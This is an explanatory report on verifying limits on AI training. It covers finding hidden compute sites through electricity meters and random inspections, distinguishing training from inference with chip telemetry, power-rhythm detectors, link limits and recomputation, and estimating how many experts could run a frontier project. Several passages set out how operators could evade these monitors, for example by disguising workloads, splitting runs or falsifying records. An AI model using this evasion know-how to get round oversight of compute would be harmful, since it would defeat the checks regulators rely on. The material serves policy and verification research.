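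About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. This estimate is rough because most of the sample came from universities and public bodies, and it includes no buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts, the range where a 16-chip site would fall.

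Some of the buildings on the list would have innocent reasons for using power around the clock. An estimated 116,000 American commercial buildings had server rooms, according to a 2018 survey. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at the chips.

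### Comparing meters along the grid

A verifier can also compare meters at different points in the grid. Electricity flows from a substation along lines called feeders, of which the United States has about 200,000, and then to individual customers. The power entering a feeder should equal the sum of its customers' readings plus the energy lost as heat in the wires and transformers:

unexplained power = upstream reading − sum of downstream readings − expected losses

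A large remainder suggests that somebody is using electricity without a working meter. The remainder is easier to interpret than the feeder's total because subtracting metered use removes the ordinary ups and downs of metered customers.

Parshall tested the idea with meter recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus. The meters were precise enough, since two on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.2 kilovolt-amperes, a tiny fraction of a 16-chip site's load. But the campus's normal activity could hide a 26-kilowatt site switching on. On a substation meter reading about 1 megawatt, the largest ordinary jump each day was 30 to 53 kilowatts.

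Subtracting the downstream meters reduced the usual variation to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so the same site would stand out clearly. But the largest unexplained jump on a typical day was still 19 to 24 kilowatts, only slightly smaller than the signal. The method detects only changes in power use, so it would miss a site that was already running when monitoring began, until it stopped or restarted. Nobody has yet tried it for this purpose on a utility's own feeder, which may serve over a thousand customers whose meters report only every 15 minutes or every hour.

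Faster meters could make it possible to detect training by its power cycle. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange data, and in the jobs Parshall studied this cycle took 10 to 16 seconds. Parshall added the recorded power use of real training jobs to recordings from two campuses and tested whether software could find the pattern. At a single building's meter, the software often found it in every hour of the test. Results were much worse higher up the grid and depended heavily on how the site was wired.

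False alarms would make power-based detection hard to use nationally. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often it mistakes other activity for training. Parshall's tests provide some evidence. Most of the detectors came close to their target of one false alarm a day, though a few produced about ten times as many. Even one a day on each of the country's 200,000 feeders would total six million a month.

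### How British Columbia looked for stolen power

The closest precedent for this kind of search comes from Canada, where by the early 2010s cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, British Columbia's main power company. Parshall used police records of seized equipment to estimate that the lights at each site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. At that rate, 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing power, but there may have been as few as 1,200 if ventilation and cooling used as much power as they do in American cannabis farms.

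BC Hydro installed smart meters for its customers and then built a system to compare the meter readings with the power entering each feeder. By the end of 2015, this system had 9,116 measuring points across about 1,500 feeders, mostly on equipment the company already owned. Software ranked the discrepancies, and investigators went to the suspicious sections of the grid to find the building responsible.

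BC Hydro reports that theft fell by more than 80 percent, though an opposition politician disputed its figures. Most of the decline probably came from the smart meters and analyzing data on customers and transformers, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the company only began adding feeder equipment to its search in late 2014. Before the smart meters, it recorded about 430 to 590 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites by Parshall's estimate.

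The search shows that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads of roughly the right size. But the growers were stealing electricity, and a covert AI developer could pay for it. A paid load appears in both the upstream and downstream readings, so comparing them would not reveal it. The verifier would have to recognize the load from the customer's meter, and the utility would have no financial reason to help.

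Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match in that respect, because many miners pay their bills. In 2018, a utility in Chelan County, Washington, found 28 unauthorized mining operations partly by watching for sustained increases in consumption. China had more trouble after authorities began closing mines in 2021. Its apparent share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell almost to zero by August but was back at 22 percent in September, which researchers at Cambridge interpreted as a sign of significant underground mining. The central government did not order a nationwide analysis of abnormal electricity use until that month, so the rebound is better evidence about the early closures than about monitoring the grid.

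### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

The hardest site to find is one that shares an electricity meter with a larger business. If the site adds little to the business's usual consumption, its owner may not appear on any list of suspicious customers. Parshall assumes that the verifier would notice an increase of more than a fifth, so the business has to use at least five times as much power as the hidden site. About 235,000 locations in the United States use enough to hide 16 chips. The verifier could inspect some of them at random.

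Suppose there are N possible hosts and k of them contain a hidden site. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the hosts, each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − f, and all of them escape with probability (1 − f)^k. The inspectors need to find only one site to expose the run. To have a 95 percent chance of doing so, they have to reduce the probability that all escape to 5 percent:

(1 − f)^k = 0.05

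number of inspections = N × f = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that a 10^26 run would need 131 sites of 16 chips to finish in two years, roughly the longest that a developer would sensibly train under a strict treaty. With 235,000 hosts (N) and 131 sites in the run (k), inspectors would have to visit about 2.3 percent of the hosts, which is about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year.

A smaller run is much harder to catch because inspectors have far fewer sites to find. A 10^25 run needs only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to visit about 21 percent of the hosts, or 24,000 a year. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

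| Size of run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | If half of the visits to hidden sites fail | If the size of the sites is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |

The table does not include the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 20 H100s for two years, so two small sites would be enough. By the same formula, inspectors would have to visit 78 percent of the hosts, or about 91,000 a year. Random inspections are therefore a reasonable defense against covert runs at California's threshold, but they are an expensive defense at the EU's threshold and a poor one at the draft treaty's limit.

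A memory limit would help most with large runs. Parshall calculates that if each site were limited to the memory of 16 H100s, a 10^26 run would need 298 sites instead of 131, which would cut the number of inspections to about 1,200 a year. At 10^25, the number of sites would rise only from 13 to 15.

Using fewer and larger sites would not help the developer either. Satellites might miss a single cluster of about 2,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two years, but the cluster would draw over 3 megawatts. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to hide that draw. Inspectors could cover nearly all of them in two years with 329 visits a year. The number of large industrial sites is modeled because no survey counts them directly.

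The 95 percent target is a political choice. In a simple model of deterrence, a rational developer cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

Someone who values a successful run 19 times as much as avoiding the penalty would therefore cheat unless the chance of being caught was at least 95 percent. If the stakes were higher, the verifier could raise the target to 99 percent with about 40 percent more inspections. A larger penalty would also help deter cheating.

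### Testing the assumptions

The inspection counts assume that the verifier notices every hidden site that adds more than a fifth to its host's consumption. Parshall tested a simple version of this check by adding the load of a 16-chip site to real records from 804 meters. Software flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20 percent and stayed up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites at hosts where they should have been easy to catch, depending on the host's size.

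There are several times as many of these smaller hosts as large ones, so the missed cases nearly double the number of buildings inspectors have to consider. If half the visits to hidden sites also failed, the number of inspections would roughly quadruple, to about 10,000 a year for a 10^26 run and more than 90,000 for a 10^25 run.

The software also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when Parshall had added nothing. About 1.2 million American accounts use at least as much power as a 16-chip site. If the software flagged the same share of them, it would produce about 26,000 false alarms, almost as many cases as OSHA inspects in a year. Requiring the load factor to rise as well removed about three-quarters of the false alarms, but this stricter check missed 46 to 69 percent of the sites that the simpler one had caught. Parshall expects better data and methods to improve both results.

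Nobody has measured how often an inspector would recognize a hidden site after reaching the right building. If one visit fails because the operator has hidden the equipment well, a second visit may fail for the same reason. The calculations treat each visit as an independent chance of detection, so they overstate how much repeated inspections help.

The number of inspections may be less of an obstacle than the comparison with OSHA suggests. The Spanish power company Endesa carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. But its staff mostly checked meters and wiring, while an AI inspector would have to search a business and identify its computers.

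More efficient chips will make sites harder to detect from their power use. With newer hardware, a site with 16 H100-equivalents draws about 15 to 18 kilowatts instead of 26. Smaller businesses could then hide that draw, so there would be more possible hosts and more inspections needed to cover them.

Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A small generator or solar panels would not appear in a utility's records. Running 16 chips this way would require steady fuel deliveries or a large area of panels with batteries. Neighbors or suppliers might notice, but no one has estimated how often they would. Parshall notes that official reports on generation, production and emissions provide another check on the largest industrial hosts.

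Access to meter data raises legal questions too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the searches of customer records in Sacramento. American law protects businesses less than homes from searches, and officials can sometimes inspect commercial premises with an administrative warrant, which requires less evidence than a criminal one. Parshall expects hidden sites to be on commercial and industrial meters, so a verifier could avoid collecting household data. About 85 percent of the country's commercial meters are already smart meters that can record consumption at least hourly, but a law would still have to give the verifier access to the readings.

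A country's inspectors can also find only sites on its own territory. If half of the 131 sites in a 10^26 run were abroad, the United States would need about 5,300 inspections a year instead of 2,650 to have the same chance of finding one. Other countries could share the work, but they would need similar powers and records.

The most important assumption is that the meter readings are honest. Parshall limits the main conclusion to a government looking for a private developer in its own country, using data it can trust. A foreign verifier would depend on readings from the other country's utilities, which a government hiding a training run could alter. Satellite images of power plants would not expose the deception, because all 131 sites together would draw only about 3.4 megawatts.

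## Checking whether declared data centers are training

A verifier that knows a data center's location still has to find out what its chips are doing. An operator can switch the same chips between training and inference without changing anything visible from outside. At a rented site, even the operator may not know what the chips are doing, because a tenant can lie about its work or rent on behalf of someone else.

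The available checks differ mainly in how much access they need. The table starts with business records and ends with methods that depend on the chip or the software it runs.

| Check | What it shows | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Cost to the operator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents the chips | The cloud provider | Small | Providers already keep customer records |
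| Chip-hour accounting | Whether declared jobs fill the available time | The job records, unless it reruns some jobs | Small, plus any reruns | No robust demonstration |
| Power meters | Whether power use looks like training | Its own meter | No slowdown | Tests on simulated sites and single chips |
| Limits on links between racks | Whether racks can exchange training updates quickly | Inspectors and the limiting device | Blocks ordinary training, barely affects text | Possible with about a year's notice |
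| Recorded traffic and recomputation | Whether declared jobs produced the recorded data | Its own recorder and a secure place to rerun jobs | Storage and some computing | Designs and software prototypes |
| Features built into chips | Which software and data a chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Possibly new chips | Not yet secure against a state |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a stated computation was done correctly | The mathematics and its implementation | Very high for each proof | Models far below frontier size |

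### What cloud providers know about their customers

Cloud providers already need to know whom to bill, so they can start checking customers without new technology. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for providers to keep records, verify what customers tell them and sometimes enforce the rules. The US export rule of November 2026 already requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

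A provider may know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is computing. A tenant could describe a training run as a chatbot service, or divide it among several providers. If five providers each hosted a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP run, each would record only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator would need all five sets of records to see that the run had reached California's threshold. Seferis and Fist argue that such splitting is detectable, but their argument depends on each provider recognizing training on its own chips.

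Rahman and Tajdari built and tested a classifier that a provider could use to detect training without seeing the customer's data or code. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting them does not slow the chip. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, the classifier correctly identified 98.2 percent as training or other work. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training, so a provider with 10,000 such jobs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

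The researchers then tried 20 families of disguises, each time testing the classifier on a family left out of its training data. It caught at least 90 percent of the runs in 15 families, but accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads was 43 to 87 percent. It detected at least 99.6 percent of training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses several chips, although the largest test used only eight.

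The provider can rely on these readings because a tenant controls only its own software, but a verifier that distrusts the provider cannot rely on them, because the provider could falsify them.

### Adding up chip-hours

Chip-hour accounting tests whether the declared jobs account for all of a site's available chip time. A site with 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3, has about 393,000 chip-hours a day. If the job records cover 95 percent of them, the other 5 percent equals about 820 chips running continuously. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 820 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, twice the EU's threshold.

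A gap of that size does not prove cheating, because an honest site can easily lose 5 percent of its hours to failures and restarts. Meta's chips, for example, did useful work a little more than 90 percent of the time. A dishonest operator could also hide the gap by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. To catch this, the verifier has to rerun some of the jobs, measure how much computing time or memory they need, and compare the total with the site's capacity. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes this approach as probably practical but says nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

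Electricity might seem to offer an independent check on the total, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format and even with the values in the calculation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. Operations in the same 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The researchers used such ranges to limit how much hidden work could fit within an honest-looking electricity total:

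hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × number of declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, the researchers calculated that a power meter could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The calculation combines several worst cases that may never occur together. In a test, however, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity while matching an honest run's energy use.

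Rerunning the declared work would lower the worst case to 0.34 only if the verifier knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing that speed is ready for use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the figure falls to 0.059. These results come from single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend them to a whole data center.

### The rhythm of training in a power meter

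Power readings are more useful for recognizing training than for measuring how much took place. During a large training run, a site's power consumption drops about once a second, when the chips pause their calculations to exchange results. Inference doesn't cause these regular drops because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a way to find this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. The difficulty is that a slow chip or a congested network can change the length of the cycle, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the strongest frequencies in each. It then looks for a path through them that stays strong without jumping around:

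score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

The software flags training if the best path scores above a set limit. Similar methods can track a moving vessel's sound in sonar recordings.

The researchers tested the software on simulated power readings from a site running one large job alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the software detected at least 96 percent of large training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a large run. The cycle's frequency drifted in these simulations, and even a modest drift reduced the detection rate of the better of two fixed-frequency tests from 98 percent to 59 percent.

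The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Utility meters that report every 15 minutes or every hour are therefore far too slow, but a verifier could add a suitable meter to an existing site without slowing its chips.

The researchers then tested eight ways of concealing training. The software still detected training in at least 95 percent of the five-minute periods in 43 of the 46 settings. The strongest concealment hid training in up to 73 percent of the periods, but a real run lasts much longer than five minutes. When the software combined the evidence over time, with a false-alarm target of 0.1 percent for each run, it caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Most of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped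 this test however long the verifier watched.

Concealment also made training less efficient. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, an operator using the strongest form of concealment needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a run that would normally take 10^26 FLOP would need almost 2 × 10^26. Another form needed 267 percent more compute, and the software caught all of those runs within six hours. The extra compute needed at frontier scale is uncertain because the model was so small and better tuning reduced the 93 percent to 81 percent.

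Kimpson and colleagues simulated training and inference rather than measuring a real data center with many chips. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to design the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. Detection and false-alarm rates at a real site could therefore be quite different.

Activities other than training can also have a regular rhythm. When the researchers simulated five of them, including regularly timed inference requests, several detection methods classified nearly all of them as training. The method also does not show how large a run is, which is a problem at sites where small training jobs are legal. It may miss some real training, because it searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds and the jobs in Parshall's study had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles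 by analyzing longer pieces of the recording.

Batteries that smooth a data center's power demand could also remove the rhythm from its main meter's readings, and an operator might install them only to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries.

### Sensors on a chip's power cable

A sensor on an individual chip's power cable can pick up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the cable of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity in five-second samples, and their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. It could also do this for models it had not encountered before.

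They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the software caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a test for the moment when training updates the model raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss a new kind. A verifier can instead record the work that the operator is allowed to do and look for anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU, using recordings of inference and idle time. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate per chip, a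 10,000-chip site would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. If the verifier leaves out a type of permitted work, the system usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the system can later miss training without any sign of a problem. In one test, this happened when training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that checking the system with known training exposes some but not all of these failures.

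The test used a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. Both experiments required a sensor on the individual chip, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect real agreements to provide access only to the power supply of a rack or building.

### Limiting the links between racks

A verifier can also make training difficult at a site that is supposed to do only inference. In ordinary training, racks exchange large updates, while in inference they mostly receive questions and send answers. The essay on slowing AI training estimates that a rack with about 100 H100-equivalents doing inference takes in only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. It considers replacing the links between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones limited to 100 kilobytes a second. A 10-gigabyte update that now takes a fortieth of a second would then take about 28 hours.

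Even training methods designed for slow connections would be difficult to use. Each site training Covenant-72B sent roughly 2 gigabytes after every 20 minutes of work, and sending that much at the lower speed would take more than five hours. Better compression or less frequent exchanges could reduce the delay.

Inspectors can see whether a cable is missing without reading any of the operator's data, but they also have to make sure nobody adds another connection. The essay estimates that governments could remove the links or install secure limits with a year's notice. The limits would interfere with services that send or receive video and would prevent both legal and illegal training, so they suit only sites reserved for inference.

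### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating and scoring the model's practice attempts, which is inference. A rack generating code for a customer does almost the same work as one generating practice code for a new model, except that the practice answers are then used to train the model.

Reinforcement learning can use inference to produce training data, which weakens every check that only distinguishes training from inference. A power meter could correctly show that a rack is running inference even though the answers it produces are helping to train a model. Limiting the links between racks does little to stop this work, because sending text takes much less capacity than sending training updates. The updates take a smaller share of the computation and could happen on other chips. If the rules count all computation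 used in reinforcement learning, a verifier who ignored the inference would also underestimate the size of the run.

The essay therefore concludes that link limits and current recomputation prototypes would hardly slow reinforcement learning. By its calculations, any one of three stronger measures would probably make reinforcement learning impractical with today's methods. The verifier could account for more than 95 percent of a site's computation, erase the racks' memory every few minutes and reload only approved models, or recompute answers accurately enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic unexplained. Memory wipes are probably impractical, according to the essay, because a verifier may not be able to confirm that more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory is clear. The essay adds that better training methods could overcome all three measures.

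Recomputation helps detect training because it tests whether an answer came from the model the operator declared. A model in training keeps changing, so its answers will gradually stop matching those of the declared model.

### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

To recompute an answer later, the verifier needs a reliable record of what entered and left the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to create one. It sits on every data connection between the data center and the outside world and calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

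The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching data to a secure facility. The facility first checks that the data produces the same hashes. It then reruns the declared model on the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The operator cannot rewrite the data after learning which hashes the verifier chose, because the new data would produce different hashes.

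Suppose a data center handles a billion requests a day and the operator falsifies one record in every thousand. If p is the fraction of false records and the verifier checks k records at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 100 checks, the chance of detecting the cheating is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. If the operator keeps cheating at the same rate and the verifier makes 100 checks every day, the chance rises to 96 percent after 32 days. By then the verifier has made 3,200 checks, one for every 10 million requests. These chances would be the same if the site handled ten times as many requests.

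The method is much weaker against rare cheating. If the operator falsified only 1,000 records over the 32 days, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that the facility recognizes every false record it checks. If it recognized only half of them, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 96 to 80 percent.

False records are hard to recognize because computers round numbers, so doing the same calculation in a different order can give a slightly different answer. In the prototypes that the essay describes, an operator could change about 1 percent of the outputs without arousing suspicion. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can reproduce inference exactly if the operator records enough information about how it ran and the software avoids certain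 operations. This did not slow inference, and Cankaya's software could imitate the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs without having the same chips. Exact reproduction could expose most of the changes that rounding differences would otherwise hide.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check a fine-tuning job without repeating all of it. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers and saves hashes of the data passing between them during fine-tuning. The customer can later choose a few blocks and training steps to rerun on protected hardware, but has to trust that hardware.

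The recording device designed by Cankaya and colleagues uses optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber-optic cable, so that each side can check the other's equipment. The two sides do not need a processor that both trust. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send out the results of a hidden job unnoticed, but it would not stop the job from running. Guards or cameras would still have to prevent the operator from using another connection. The researchers also leave the design of the recomputation facility to others.

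### Features built into the chips

A chip could in principle record its own activity and sign the record so that nobody could alter it. Baker and colleagues write that this would offer the most complete view of how operators use their chips. Some security features that could help are already common, including secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Location verification similarly relies on a signed reply from the chip.

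Overhead depends on how much the chip records. Collecting the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used adds almost no overhead. They cite another system that used detailed performance counters and made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which is far too slow for continuous monitoring.

Security is harder to solve than overhead. The classifier is useful against a dishonest operator only if the operator cannot switch off or falsify the readings, which Rahman and Tajdari say requires protection in the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues report that such protection does not yet exist. A foreign verifier would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a capable government. A software update cannot remove a flaw hidden in the silicon, and Baker and colleagues warn that states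 may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it performed a stated computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. For example, the operator could prove that a particular model produced an answer without showing the model's parameters. The verifier would not need to trust the operator's chips, since an incorrect computation should not produce a valid proof.

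Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The zkLLM system needs about 800 seconds of GPU time to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The verifier can limit this work by asking for proofs of only a random sample, after the operator has committed to its records. At zkLLM's speed, about 30 GPUs could produce the 3,200 proofs from the earlier example in a day. Frontier models are much larger and would need more GPUs.

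A valid proof also establishes only what its designers specified. Kimpson and colleagues cite work in which a "hollow" model could pass a zero-knowledge check on inference with little computation. And a proof that the operator carried out its declared job does not show that the chips ran no other jobs. The verifier would still have to account for the remaining capacity or record the site's traffic.

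### Keeping the operator's secrets

For recomputation, the secure facility needs the model itself and records that include customers' questions and the answers they received. A government that uses AI for military or intelligence work may be even less willing than a company to share this material with a rival.

External sensors avoid copying the data, but their recordings can still reveal private details of a model. Researchers have used magnetic signals from a GPU's power supply to work out a model's structure, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work that recovered a model's parameters from physical signals. An operator may therefore want the sensor to report only whether it has found training, but the verifier will want enough of the recording to check that result.

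If the operator sends hashes instead of data, the verifier receives nothing readable during normal operation. But selected records still have to be sent somewhere for recomputation. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have inspected, which would run the checks without revealing the underlying data. The operator would have to trust that the facility doesn't leak secrets, and the verifier would have to trust that it doesn't return false results. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the facility unnecessary, because the private data would stay with the operator.

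Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt most users. If the monitoring equipment can also restrict how chips are used, they want several parties to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise, a system for checking a treaty could give one government control over another's data centers.

### How soon a full system could exist

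Two major reviews from July 2025 considered whether states could build such a system. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that distributed training will become easy, algorithmic progress may be rapid, and even secret government work may need checking. They propose installing simple verification devices in data centers and building the shared facility for private recomputation.

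Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but their summary gives no date for when these will be ready. They expect operators to be able to get around both chip features and external devices until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner because they do not need new technology. The reviews largely agree about what is missing, but Harack and colleagues are more willing to estimate how long it would take to build.

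By the end of November 2026, researchers had made progress on several parts of such a system. Rahman and Tajdari had a working classifier for chip readings, and external sensors had detected training on a single H200. Cankaya had software that recomputes inference exactly. Cankaya and colleagues had designed the network recorder but not built it.

These tests involved at most a few chips, so they do not show that the parts would work together in a data center with thousands. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external power meter, but they do not yet have the necessary hardware.

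## Measuring how many people can train a frontier model

A covert developer needs both chips and people who can train a large model on them. A verifier might notice forty of these people leaving their jobs at once if only a few hundred in the world could do the work, but the forty would be easy to miss if tens of thousands could. Published estimates range from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions, mostly because they count people with different skills.

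### The jobs in a training run

Training a frontier model takes at least five kinds of work. Pretraining researchers design the model and decide which ideas to try at full scale. Systems engineers divide the calculations among thousands of chips and write the software that recovers from failures. Data teams collect, filter and mix the text and images. Reinforcement learning teams build practice tasks and the programs that score the answers. Data center staff keep the machines powered, cooled and repaired.

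Technical reports rarely credit data center staff, but some divide the other contributors by role. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a South Korean model built with government support, lists 18 people in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance.

One person often does several jobs, so adding up the people in each role can overstate the size of a team. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, lists 23 core contributors under seven roles, with 48 entries in total, more than twice the number of people. Eight of the contributors handled training and infrastructure, and five of those eight also prepared pretraining data.

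Post-training seems to take a growing share of the staff. *K2-V2* credits eight people with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team with many of the same members, names 30 people for post-training data alone. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similar shift. DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms and attributes nearly all of the improvement to better practice tasks and environments. A covert project that copied this approach could use existing algorithms but would need to produce a great many tasks.

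### Written recipes and practical experience

Much of the recipe for a large model is public. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the number of layers, the batch size, the 45 trillion tokens of training data, and when DeepSeek reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model. It also includes some lessons that a newcomer would otherwise have to learn by experiment. For example, DeepSeek's program for collecting web pages favored sites that were mostly text, so the company had to restart it from a public web archive to find more images. DeepSeek also found that higher-resolution images improved an early stage of vision training but made little difference to the finished model.

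A reader can't learn from a list of settings which alternatives failed or how to choose the settings for a larger model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale. Researchers therefore need larger trial runs to decide which ideas to keep. Scher, who is also the lead author of the draft treaty, cites a study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. A small team could invent a useful method on hardware that no verifier would find, but it would need a larger cluster to learn whether the method helps a frontier model.

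Companies' budgets suggest that reading papers is a poor substitute for this experience. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of the computing they pay for on experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study what their competitors publish.

Diagnosing failures takes experience too. When a run slows down or the model stops improving, the cause could be a faulty chip, a software bug, bad data or a poor choice of settings. Recovery systems like those at Meta and ByteDance now handle many hardware faults automatically, but they help less when every machine is working and the model is still learning badly. It is unclear how long a good engineer needs to learn this kind of diagnosis.

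### Counting the experts

Scher and colleagues made the most transparent estimate of the whole community by adding up the contributors named for six major models:

GPT-5 (470) + Gemini 1.5 (1,135) + Llama 3 (559) + DeepSeek-V3 (199) + Qwen3 (177) + Kimi K2 (168) = 2,708

They then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for people at companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count them. This allowance makes up almost half of the estimate.

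Contributor lists are inconsistent. For Llama 3, Scher and colleagues counted 559 contributors where Baker and colleagues had counted 529. DeepSeek's lists vary more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dated June, names 270 people in research and engineering. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, dated September, names 465, although its model has about a third as many parameters as the largest V4 model. DeepSeek may have hired more people, credited a wider group or added staff for the new model's image training, so the longer list does not mean that the smaller model needed 195 more experts.

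Adding lists together also counts people twice if they have changed companies, and it includes people who contributed only a little. It leaves out anyone doing secret work.

Different definitions of an expert produce very different totals:

| Who is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one executive would trust with a frontier project | under 150 | Opinion in an interview |
| Named contributors to six major models | 2,708 | Sum of contributor lists |
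| Technical staff at leading AI companies | about 5,000 | Same sum, plus an allowance for missing companies |
| People who attend top AI conferences | about 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions | Course enrollments and software accounts |

The figure of 150 comes from David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab and was describing the people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Scher and colleagues give no method for it, so a verifier should not treat it as a count. The hardware total has a method, but it includes all 263,000 employees of Samsung and all 208,000 of Huawei, most of whom have nothing to do with training models. The largest estimates rely on figures such as the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular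 online machine learning course.

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate for monitoring. That would include anyone who could join a project and become useful. The number of people who have already worked on a leading model is closer to a few thousand.

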